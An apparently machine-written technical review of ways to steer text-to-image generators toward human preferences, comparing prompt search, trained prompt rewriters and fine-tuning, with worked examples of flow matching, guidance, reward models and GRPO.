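# Prompt optimisation versus fine-tuning for steering text-to-image models toward human preferences

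## How a text-to-image model follows a prompt, and where it can be steered

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. People now make 4 billion images a week with one company's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The pictures do not always match what people want. Some leave out or muddle something the prompt asks for, which is a failure of prompt fidelity. Others show every requested item but still look flat or ugly. One remedy is prompt optimisation, which means changing the text that the model receives. Another is fine-tuning, which means training the model further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Much recent work falls between the two, which is possible because of how the model processes a prompt internally.

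### From words to pixels

Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, use the prompt "a cherry tree in winter" as an example. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model from 2024, draws the tree in spring blossom. Most current models process such a prompt in three parts, and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, built by Alibaba's Qwen team. (Alibaba has since released version 2.1, which Abdulrahman and colleagues also tested.)

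First, a language model called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector depends on context, so the one for "winter" is affected by the "cherry tree" before it. Developers commonly take these vectors from the encoder's last layer, and *i1* (2026), a published recipe for building an open model, does the same. The prompt doesn't mention snow or bare branches, so no vector stands for them, and any that appear in the picture have to come from "winter".

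Text encoders also limit how long a prompt can be. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) uses limits of 512 tokens for FLUX.2 Klein and 1,024 for the original Qwen-Image, while the CLIP encoders long used in the Stable Diffusion family accept only 77. A short request rewritten as a paragraph fits easily within the newer models' limits but would exceed CLIP's.

The second part, the generator, turns noise into an image, guided by the encoded prompt. It works on a compressed form of the image called the latent. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the latent for an image 1,024 pixels square is a 64 × 64 grid with 64 numbers at each position, about a twelfth as many numbers as the pixels hold. The grid starts as random noise fixed by a single number, the seed, so a different seed gives a different image of the same cherry tree. The generator then removes the noise in steps, 40 in the full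 Qwen-Image-2.0 and 4 in a faster version. The team made the faster version by distillation, which means training one model or setup to reproduce the behaviour of another.

Finally, a decoder from a separate network, the variational autoencoder, expands the clean latent into pixels. Steering methods generally don't change this decoder.

### Flow matching and guidance

What the generator computes at each step depends on how its developers trained it. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, predict the noise in the current image. Most newer models use flow matching. Its training recipe starts from a real image's latent, x₀, and some random noise, ε, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

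x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The generator receives the mixture, the value of t and the text vectors of the caption, and learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, the direction that leads from image to noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards:

x(t′) = x(t) + (t′ − t) · v

Suppose one number in the latent starts as noise at −1 and should end at 2. The true velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A step from t = 1 to t = 0.75 moves the number to −1 + (−0.25)(−3) = −0.25, which is exactly the mixture for t = 0.75. With perfect velocities, one step would be enough. But many different pictures are compatible with the same noise and prompt, and the generator predicts an average over them, so it takes a small step, predicts again from the slightly cleaner latent, and continues. The text vectors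 are an input to every prediction, so changing a word in the prompt changes the predicted velocity at all 40 steps.

Left at that, many generators follow prompts rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the pull of the text. During training the developers blank out some of the prompts (one in ten for Qwen-Image-2.0), so the generator also learns to predict a velocity for no prompt at all. At each step of generation it makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a scale w:

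v = v(empty) + w · (v(prompt) − v(empty))

A guidance scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and raising it can have a very large effect. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a base version of FLUX.2 Klein scored 0.30 on GenEval at a scale of 1 and 0.73 at a scale of roughly 4 (the paper gives 3.5 in one place and 4 in another). GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The model's text-rendering accuracy also rose, from 0.14 to 0.55. These gains came without changing the prompt or the weights, so a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning means little unless both use sensible guidance settings.

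### One aim and four things to change

Methods that look very different share an aim, and one formula covers them. Write p₀ for the raw prompt, the text exactly as the user wrote it, and p for the text that actually enters the encoder E. The generator G has weights θ and starts from noise ε, and a reward R scores how good an image is for a given prompt. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

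J = average over ε of R( G(E(p), ε; θ), p₀ )

This objective slightly broadens the one that *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines for prompts alone. Each family of methods changes a different symbol in it.

| What changes | How | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The words, p | Prompt search tries many wordings and keeps the one whose images score best; a prompt rewriter, a language model, writes a fuller prompt before generation | Encoder and generator |
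| The text vectors, E(p) | Optimise the vectors directly, or train the encoder that makes them | Generator |
| The noise, ε | Generate from several seeds and keep the best image, or adjust the noise itself | Words and all weights |
| The weights, θ | Fine-tune the generator | Usually the words |

The vectors are the least familiar place to steer the model. *IPGO* (Ye, Wedel and Zhang, 2025) inserts a few trainable vectors before and after those of the raw prompt and adjusts them to raise the reward, while the encoder and generator stay frozen. The resulting sequence steers the image much as extra words would, but it need not correspond to any actual sentence.

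Choosing among seeds helps only if they produce different images. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's images of the same prompt are, on a scale where 1 means identical. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored from 0.58 to 0.72. FLUX.1-dev, a more capable model from 2024, scored 0.92 to 0.93, which fell to 0.84 or 0.85 when a language model varied the wording. For someone who wants a very different picture from a model like FLUX.1-dev, changing the wording will therefore be more effective than changing the seed.

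The last term in the formula is p₀, the user's original prompt, rather than the rewritten prompt p. If images were scored against p, a system could raise its score by replacing hard requests with easy ones. For example, a rewriter might turn "a cherry tree in winter" into "a red apple on a white table", and a perfectly drawn apple would score well despite being worthless to the user. Scoring against p would also penalise images for omitting details that the rewriter added. In *APE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show a rewriter expanding "a photo of a green hot dog" with relish, lettuce, a slice of tomato and melted cheddar, so an image would be marked down for lacking cheese the user never requested. Kim and colleagues therefore evaluate the reward on the original prompt. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) had already done the same for their measure of relevance in *Optimizing Prompts for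 Text-to-Image Generation*, an early paper on trained rewriters. Keeping p₀ fixed also makes it possible to compare prompting and fine-tuning by the same standard.

Averaging over ε reduces the chance that a prompt scores well because of a favourable noise sample. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues pick the best prompt using one set of noise samples and report its score on ten others.

### Where the reward comes from

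Asking people to judge every image during training would be far too slow. A reward model takes their place: it scores an image, usually together with its prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Its training data consist largely of preference pairs, each made up of two images for one prompt and a record of which one someone preferred. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out the standard way of learning from them, the Bradley-Terry model. It treats the probability that people prefer image A to image B as

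P(A over B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Some rewards can be computed by a fixed rule, without a model of human preferences. For prompts that ask for a specific number of objects, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the counting error by the number requested and subtracts the result from one, so an image with three apples instead of four scores 0.75. Such rules are hard to dispute, but they cover very little of what people care about in a picture. Reward models cover more of it, but they make mistakes.

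Those mistakes are the reason for the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the original. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the original, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a flow-matching generator, the divergence at each step is proportional to the squared gap between the velocities that the new and the old weights predict. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes the penalty as an anchor that preserves the model's general capabilities. When Liu and colleagues trained on a human-preference reward without the penalty, image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed. They count this as reward hacking, which means raising a reward model's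 score in ways that people do not prefer. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached a similarly high reward and kept its variety, though training took longer. Rewriters can drift as well, and Hao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to theirs.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-3 LoRA trains a 1,000 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 1,000 matrix, then adds their product to the original. This requires training 6,000 numbers instead of a million. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, two LoRA methods for fine-tuning the generator trained 0.60 and 0.79 million parameters. Their own method, which inserts text vectors, needed 0.47 million, while fine-tuning the whole text encoder took 123 million. Changing the generator can therefore involve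 training fewer parameters than changing how the model encodes a prompt.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Much of the recent work, on rewriters and on generators, uses the same reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It scores several attempts at one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Say the generator makes four images of the winter cherry tree from four seeds, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22. An image's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

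| Score | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Training then shifts the weights so that the denoising steps that produced the two better images become more probable and those that produced the two worse ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. Other reinforcement learning methods train an extra network, called a critic, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

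An image's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would give exactly the same four advantages, so a reward model's small errors can affect training as much as real differences in quality. If all four images score the same, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the prompt. Wang and colleagues see this as a growing problem because modern generators produce such similar images for the same prompt.

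GRPO can't be applied directly to flow matching because the usual sampler is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so its steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step during training, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of latents at each noise level unchanged. They also found that 10 steps per image were enough for training, though the finished model still used 40.

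The same arithmetic works when the attempts are four rewrites of the raw prompt rather than four images. A frozen generator, whose weights do not change, draws an image from each rewrite, the reward scores the images, and the advantages are used to train the language model that wrote the rewrites. Huang and colleagues train small rewriters this way. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes GRPO training for both the rewriter and the generator, in separate stages, and Wang and colleagues train the two together in one loop.

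The Qwen team also sorts its model's failures by cause. If the generator has the ability but the prompt is poorly worded, the team leaves the fix to the prompt rewriter. The team changes the reward when a failure suggests too little reinforcement learning, and adds training data when the model lacks knowledge. The disagreement over steering is largely about how common each cause is. One camp holds that generators can already draw most of what people ask for, and would change the prompt. Another would change the weights so that a plainly worded request produces a good picture. Some researchers try to get the benefit of one approach through the other. Abdulrahman and colleagues, for example, train a text encoder to give "a cherry tree in winter" the effect of a rewriter's much longer version without running the rewriter.

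## The case for better words: prompts written by hand and found by search

People tend to type only a few words when they want a picture, while the captions that a generator learned from are often long and specific. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failed images to this mismatch. In their view, the generator can already make the picture the user would prefer, and the task is to find a prompt that produces it.

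Changing a prompt also has practical advantages over changing a model's weights. Anyone can read a prompt, see what an edit did and undo it, and the generator itself stays the same. Hao and colleagues point out that prompts work even on a model that users can reach only through a company's interface, where they can't train or inspect it. The approach is only useful, though, if someone can find better wording with a reasonable amount of effort.

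### Prompts written by hand

When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, users soon found that phrases with little bearing on the subject made the picture look better. In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) give the example of a real request for a painting of a calico cat, to which the user added "cinematic lighting", "4k resolution" and the names of five artists. Jonas Oppenlaender drew up a taxonomy of such modifiers. Vivian Liu and Lydia Chilton wrote design guidelines for prompts, which Pavlichenko and Ustalov cite as confirmation that added keywords help. But users mostly judged a phrase by one image or one request, so nobody knew which phrases were responsible for the improvement. Wu and colleagues also object that this early work made much the same additions to every prompt, whatever the image lacked.

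### An experiment that separates wording from model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much wording matters when the model improves. In a preregistered online experiment in December 2023, 1,893 people each received one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. The researchers paid each participant $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

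Each participant used one of three systems without knowing which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when their contents match.

People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting came closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users by 0.0164, about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out where the gain came from, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the gain over DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

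| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people changing how they wrote once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. Their prompts were 24% longer, with the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra length was description rather than padding. The same prompts brought no reliable gain on DALL-E 2. Better words helped only on a generator that could use them, which counts against the expectation that better generators will make prompting unnecessary. However, the experiment covers only one upgrade, between two models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the estimate for the prompts' share (p = 0.024) is much less certain than the estimate for the model's.

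Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. Much of this loss came from the task, in which each participant was trying to match one exact picture, so any invented detail moved the image away from it. Someone who types "a cherry tree in winter" with no particular tree in mind might welcome the additions. The result is evidence against rewriting that ignores what the user wants, but much weaker evidence against automatic rewriting in general.

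None of the participants were expert prompt writers, and the benefit from changed prompts did not vary detectably with skill. They improved their prompts by trial and error, and a computer can try more prompts than a person can.

### Keyword search with human judges

Pavlichenko and Ustalov automated the trial and left the judging to people. They collected the 100 most popular keywords from Stable Diffusion's Discord server and represented any selection of them as a row of 100 switches, with at most 15 turned on. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones, then searched for a good selection:

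1. Start with two sets, one empty and one holding the 15 most popular keywords.
2. Append each set to 60 plain image descriptions and generate four images for each.
3. Show crowd workers two groups of four images for the same description, made with different keyword sets, and ask which group looks better.
4. Turn the choices into a ranking for each description with the Bradley-Terry model, and average each set's rank over all descriptions.
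5. Take the two best sets, swap a random stretch of switches between them, flip each switch with a probability of 1%, and test the result in the same way.

The search tried 56 keyword sets, ranked from 1 to 56, with 56 the best. On 12 descriptions held back for checking, using no keywords had an average rank of 5.4, and the 15 popular keywords averaged 12.5. The set that had won on the 60 descriptions reached 38, and included "cinematic", "colorful background" and "dramatic lighting". The researchers estimated that "colorful background" contributed the most of any keyword, ahead of favourites such as "trending on artstation".

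So keywords helped, as users believed, but users were wrong about which ones. The judges were real people, which is rare in this literature, but they chose images for their attractiveness. Using the same keywords for every request can't add an object that the model left out.

### A language model that learns from scores

Later methods search for a new wording for each request. *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues, 2024) introduced *OPT2I*, in which a language model receives the scores of earlier rewordings and proposes new ones. Its more successful version uses the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) score. A language model breaks the original prompt into yes/no questions, a second model that can read images answers them, and the score is the share of yes answers.

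One of their examples is "four teacups surrounding a kettle". The loop runs as follows, with intermediate scores that are only illustrative:

1. The language model writes four questions. Is there a kettle? Are there teacups? Are there four of them? Do they surround the kettle?
2. The frozen generator draws four images from the raw prompt. That makes 16 answers, of which 12 are yes, for a score of 75 out of 100.
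3. The language model receives the prompt, the score and the answers, with an instruction to concentrate on whatever is missing. It returns five rewordings. The generator draws four images from each, and the same four questions produce scores of 69, 75, 75, 81 and 88.
4. The five best prompts so far stay in the history, lowest score first. The language model reads them and writes five more. One of these, "surround a kettle placed at the center with four teacups", scores 100 and the search stops, after 44 images.

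In the actual experiment, the winning prompts scored 100, but the pictures still had the wrong number of teacups because the model answering the questions had accepted a wrong count. This kind of search selects prompts that raise the score, even when the score is mistaken.

On 185 hard prompts from PartiPrompts, OPT2I raised the DSG score by up to 24.9 points. Mañas and colleagues also had the language model write 150 paraphrases at once, without seeing any scores, and kept the best. This gained 22.2 points in the same setting. On ordinary photo captions, the two methods differed by only about half a point. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from trying many wordings rather than from learning which ones had worked.

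They also checked what happens if a user generates 600 images and keeps the best few. Images from OPT2I's prompts ranked first, but 600 images from the raw prompt beat 600 from random paraphrases. For someone who needs one good picture, trying more seeds was a serious alternative to rewording the prompt on those generators. It is probably a weaker alternative on newer models, where different seeds produce such similar images.

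### When nobody has told the search what to look for

OPT2I's instructions explain what the score measures. Kim and colleagues studied the case where the optimiser receives only a number, as it would if an operator swapped in a new reward model. Without the explanation, an ordinary history-based search needed about twice as many prompts to reach the same reward.

Their remedy, RATTPO, has the language model guess. In each round it compares the 16 best and 16 worst prompts so far and writes four competing hypotheses about what the reward favours, such as "specify the lighting". Each hypothesis leads to two new wordings. After 20 rounds the search has tried 160 prompts, with ten images for each. These are the results for four rewards:

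| Reward | Raw prompt | Best paraphrase | Search from history | History plus hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, a model of human preference | 0.813 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 1.191 |
| DSG, prompt fidelity | 0.475 | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.650 |
| LLMGrader, an overall mark out of 100 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| ViPer, one user's predicted taste | 0.497 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.694 |

The DSG row again shows that a history of scores added almost nothing to plain paraphrasing, this time with a 2026 language model writing the prompts. Stating a hypothesis did help. OPT2I reached 0.643 using instructions written specifically for DSG, so RATTPO made up for not having such instructions.

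The gains also carried over to scores that the search did not use. Prompts tuned for ImageReward raised HPSv2.1, another model of human preference, from 0.260 to 0.279. When a different model answered the DSG questions, the score still rose, from 0.504 to 0.635.

A language model checked the final prompts and found no change to anything the raw prompts had specified, but this doesn't rule out added details that a user may not want. In one case, "A car drives on a road" became a cream-coloured classic car on "a sunlit Mediterranean countryside road", with olive trees and lavender. The additions don't contradict the raw prompt, but a user who had a different car in mind would be in the same position as Jahani and colleagues' participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote.

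### Search with gradients

A single score says little about which word to change. One way to learn more from each image is to trace the score back through the generator to the words, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, do with DPO-Diff. (The letters stand for discrete prompt optimisation. A fine-tuning method called direct preference optimisation shares them.)

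DPO-Diff mostly leaves the raw prompt alone and searches for a negative prompt, a text describing what the picture should not contain. Classifier-free guidance has a natural place for it. Where the sampler would normally use the prediction for an empty prompt, it uses the one for the negative prompt. In the notation for flow matching:

v = v(negative) + w · (v(prompt) − v(negative))

When the guidance scale w is above 1, each step pushes the image away from the negative text. At w = 1 the negative terms cancel, so negative prompts have no effect on generators that run without guidance, including many fast distilled models.

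DPO-Diff first has GPT-4 list up to five opposites for each word of the raw prompt. It then treats each position in the negative prompt as a weighted mixture of its candidate words' vectors, generates an image, scores it with CLIP and calculates which weights to raise. Tracking that calculation through all 50 denoising steps of an early Stable Diffusion model would take about 750 gigabytes of memory, so DPO-Diff runs the generator normally to a middle step, tracks the calculation through only one step, and estimates the finished image from there. After 20 updates to the weights, an evolutionary search samples complete word lists from them and keeps the best.

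The outcome is a readable if odd list. For a man seated on a floor with a computer and some papers, the negative prompt included "female", "standing" and "emails". Wang and colleagues had tried optimising the text vectors directly and could not get the process to settle even on toy examples, which is one reason they kept to real words. (IPGO later succeeded with vectors placed around the prompt.)

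On difficult prompts from real users, DPO-Diff raised the images' score on HPSv2, a reward model not used in its search, from 48.8 to 62.4. Promptist, the trained rewriter from Hao and colleagues, reached 54.4. Five judges also compared how well the two methods' images followed the request on 100 prompts. DPO-Diff won or tied 79% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1 and 88% on the larger SDXL.

Replacing words in the raw prompt with synonyms, by contrast, brought no improvement on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that small text encoders like CLIP's don't capture the differences between synonyms. If so, the advantage of negative prompts may be limited to that generation of models, since newer generators process the prompt with a full language model. The method also needs access to the generator's internals, so it loses one of the main advantages of prompt optimisation. Its evolutionary half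 can run alone on a closed model, but it then needs more attempts.

### Search that diagnoses the image

The individual answers to DSG's questions are more informative than their average because they show what is missing from an image. Several recent methods use this information so that they need very few images.

Wu and colleagues' VisualPrompter generates one image from the raw prompt and asks the questions about it. If every answer is yes, the prompt stays as it is. Otherwise, a language model adds attributes, actions or positions to the missing items only, writes a new sentence around them and appends a few style keywords. Across four generators and two sets of test questions, the average share of yes answers rose from 78.4% to 83.0%. On the DSG questions, the gain ranged from 2.0 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.2 for FLUX.1-dev. As in the DALL-E experiment, the more capable model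 benefited more from the extra words.

In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that VisualPrompter repairs every failure by adding description. Their system, TARA, sorts failures into eight types: missing object, wrong count, wrong attribute, wrong relation, wrong action, missing or illegible text, wrong style, and an error in the image as a whole. Each type has its own repair. For a wrong count, the new prompt gives the number as both a word and a digit and asks for the objects to stand apart. For a wrong relation, it specifies positions, and for lettering, it quotes the exact string. A language model merges the repairs into one short prompt, and the generator produces one more image. TARA keeps the new image only if it yields more correct answers to the questions than the first.

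TARA beat VisualPrompter by 5.6 points on DSG and 2.6 on TIFA, a similar set of questions. Part of the lead exists because the same model diagnosed the images, decided which to keep and graded the results, so TARA's score could never fall below its starting point. When four other models did the grading, the overall lead shrank from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. Removing the rule for keeping images lowered the score by 3.6 points, about as much as removing the typed repairs (3.8). TARA adopted only 22.5% to 29.7% of its repairs, depending on the type of failure, so most targeted rewrites did not improve the image by the system's own measure.

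In a sample of 100 cases, human raters judged TARA's image better overall than the raw prompt's in 58% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 54% on FLUX.1-dev. They preferred the raw prompt's image in 24% and 26%, and the rest were ties. The paper dates from 2026, but the newest of the four generators in its main tests is Janus-Pro, from early 2025. For commercial systems such as GPT Image, the paper gives examples but no measurements.

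*Maestro* uses more images and a broader kind of feedback. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built it for Imagen 3, a closed Google model from 2024. One of their prompts describes an antique book with "knowledge is power" on the cover in thick, flowing brushed calligraphy. An early image had the right words in a thin, elegant script, so it failed a question about thick brushstrokes. Maestro generated a written explanation and a suggested edit from that failure, and the next prompt specified heavy gold paint with visible ridges. A second critic looks for general improvements that the questions don't cover.

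Another step checks each new prompt against the original questions, because the language model sometimes rewrote deliberately fantastical requests as sensible ones. Finally, a judge model compares the new image with the best one so far and keeps the better of the two. This lets Maestro weigh fidelity and attractiveness together without scoring either.

Wan and colleagues tested Maestro only on prompts for which Imagen 3 had failed to get a perfect DSG score in eight attempts. On those from PartiPrompts, the average score rose from 0.826 with the raw prompt to 0.921, compared with 0.900 for OPT2I with the same limit on images. This is some of the better evidence that the generator already has the ability, since its weights never changed and eight attempts with the original wording had not been enough. A single rewrite that followed Google's published prompting advice, without feedback, reached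 0.855, roughly a third of the full gain. The judges inside Maestro and the model that graded the results both came from Google's Gemini family, and the human comparison had only three respondents.

### What a search costs

The computation these methods require varies by a factor of almost a thousand. In *Fast Prompt Alignment for Text-to-Image Generation*, Mrini, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a reduced version of OPT2I, with two rounds of four paraphrases, on Stable Diffusion 3. The average of two fidelity scores on PartiPrompts rose from 0.787 to 0.934, though GPT-4o scored the prompts for both selection and evaluation. Even this reduced version took more than seven days to process 42,000 prompts.

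| Method | Feedback | Images per request |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, Pavlichenko and Ustalov | People's choices between groups of images | 13,440 once, for 60 descriptions; no search afterwards |
| OPT2I, Mañas and colleagues | Fidelity scores, with an answer to each question | Up to 600; about 150 on average for captions and 400 for hard prompts |
| RATTPO, Kim and colleagues | Any single score | Up to 1,600 |
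| DPO-Diff, Wang and colleagues | CLIP gradients, then CLIP scores | About 80 evaluations |
| Short paraphrase search, Mrini and colleagues | Two fidelity scores | About 8 |
| Maestro, Wan and colleagues | Failed questions, written critiques, paired comparisons | Up to 8 |
| VisualPrompter, Wu and colleagues | Failed questions | Up to 2, on average 1.64 |
| TARA, Liu and colleagues | Failed questions, sorted by type | Up to 2, on average 1.64 |

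OPT2I took 10 minutes for a typical caption and 28 for a hard prompt on a 2017 graphics processor. TARA averaged 16 seconds per prompt on newer hardware. Kim and colleagues could generate 1,600 images because their main generator, SDXL-Turbo, finishes a small image in one denoising step. The same search with a 40-step generator would be far too slow for an ordinary request.

Diagnosis has made prompt search efficient enough for use in a product, but even the most efficient of these methods has to generate and inspect an image before it can improve the prompt. Mrini and colleagues used the prompts they found by search as examples for a language model that rewrites a request in one pass, before the generator produces any image. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest running slow searches in advance to produce training data for a rewriter.

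## The case for better words: language models trained to rewrite prompts

A trained prompt rewriter moves the computation needed to search for better prompts into training. Its developers generate and score images for many thousands of requests once, and each later request needs only a single pass through a language model. This makes the case for better words stronger, because a product can practically rewrite the prompt for every picture.

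Mrini and colleagues could not train a language model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite prompts using the ones their paraphrase search had found. They instead built a one-pass rewriter that works from 100 example prompts, but it has 123 billion parameters and takes a lot of compute to run for every request. Much smaller rewriters have worked when their training included images generated from their own rewritten prompts.

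### Promptist

Hao and colleagues built their rewriter, Promptist, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2022 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. Promptist uses the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

In the first stage of training, GPT-2 learned by imitation to turn plain requests into engineered prompts. The team collected 90,000 engineered prompts from Lexica, a website where people share AI images and the prompts behind them, and made four simpler versions of each to serve as the plain requests. For "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv", one version kept only the wolf and its tail, another added back a random modifier, and an OpenAI language model wrote the other two as ordinary sentences. This produced 360,000 training pairs, each matching a simple prompt with its engineered original.

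The second stage was reinforcement learning:

1. The rewriter receives a plain prompt and writes several candidates, one of which goes forward at random. A random length limit, between 15 and 75 tokens, applies each time, because very long rewrites of short requests sometimes produced attractive images of the wrong thing.
2. The frozen generator draws three images from the rewrite.
3. A predictor trained on people's ratings of photographs scores how attractive the images are. The rewrite earns the difference between this score and the score for the raw prompt's images.
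4. CLIP measures how similar the images are to the raw prompt. The relevance reward is the smaller of 0 and 20 × similarity − 5.6.
5. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that relies on a critic network, updates the rewriter. A KL penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

The relevance reward reaches its maximum of zero at a similarity of 0.28, and a similarity of 0.26 lowers it by 0.4 points. On prompts from real users, Promptist's images averaged 0.26, while the raw prompts' images averaged 0.28. Attractiveness rose from 5.47 to 6.26, which more than offset the loss. Promptist had therefore learned to give up a little relevance for more attractive images, which its reward allowed. Images from hand-engineered prompts also averaged 0.26 for relevance, but only 5.87 for attractiveness.

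Reinforcement learning helped most with requests unlike those on Lexica. For ordinary photo captions, imitation alone raised the reward by 0.28, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 0.48. Reinforcement learning also took far more computing, at two and a half days on 32 GPUs compared with three hours on four for imitation.

Three annotators then ranked the images by how pleasing they were. They generally preferred Promptist's images to those from the raw prompts, and by a smaller margin to those from hand-engineered prompts. These rankings support the claim about attractiveness but provide little evidence about prompt fidelity. Promptist also inherited a bias toward artistic styles from Lexica. It added "digital painting" and "concept art" to "The roof is wet from the rain", which would not suit a user who wanted a photograph.

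*Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced PAE, which gives a rewriter finer control than plain text allows. PAE gives each word it adds a weight that sets how much it counts and a range of denoising steps during which it applies. A word about texture, for example, could affect only the later steps, after the layout has settled. The reward resembles Promptist's but adds a second minimum standard based on PickScore, a model of human preference. The extra control requires changes to the text encoder, so PAE, unlike Promptist, can't work through an ordinary text box.

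### Why fuller prompts help

Promptist mostly appended keywords, but current rewriters tend to write full descriptions because of how developers train generators. Captions from the web leave out most of what an image shows, so a generator trained on them has little chance to connect words with details. OpenAI's 2023 report on DALL-E 3 described fixing this by having an image-captioning model write new, detailed captions for the training set. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, credit that report with showing that such captions markedly improve prompt following. But detailed captions also differ more from the short prompts that users write.

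Developers can reduce the mismatch by training on captions of several lengths. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose training images have a one-sentence summary, a medium paragraph and a long account of the composition, subjects and style. The longest caption in a sample ran to 3,126 tokens. When all three captions are available, each is equally likely to be used in training. This should make short prompts less of a handicap, though the generator still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

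Chen and colleagues, at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, tested whether length itself helps. They captioned the same images in 15 ways and trained a separate copy of one generator on each set of captions, with the same starting weights and amount of computation. Three sets were prose of increasing length that restated the same facts. The rest were structured prompts, with named fields for the scene, each object's attributes and position, and the relations between objects. The generator's training error barely changed with longer prose but fell with each added group of fields.

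To measure how much a caption says about its image, the team used a language model that can read images and compared its predictions with and without the picture:

information = sum over content tokens of [ log p(token, given the image and earlier text) − log p(token, given earlier text only) ]

Suppose the model gives "snow" a probability of 0.1 without the picture and 0.9 with it. The word then contributes log 9, or about 2.2. A word such as "beautiful" contributes nothing if it is equally likely either way. Across the 15 generators, training error fell almost linearly as this quantity rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

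The images improved too. On GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, a generator trained on and prompted with the sparsest records scored 46.8, and one using the richest scored 57.7. However, the team trained each version only once, and the structured captions differed from the prose in both content and organisation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *i1*, the caption sets that trained better generators also tended to be longer, which seems to conflict with these findings, but the results are consistent if the longer captions contained more facts about the images.

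Padding a prompt can make an already trained generator's images worse. Chen and colleagues gave five existing models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, progressively longer prose versions of 150 prompts. For every model, an AI judge rated the images from the longest versions below those from the shortest.

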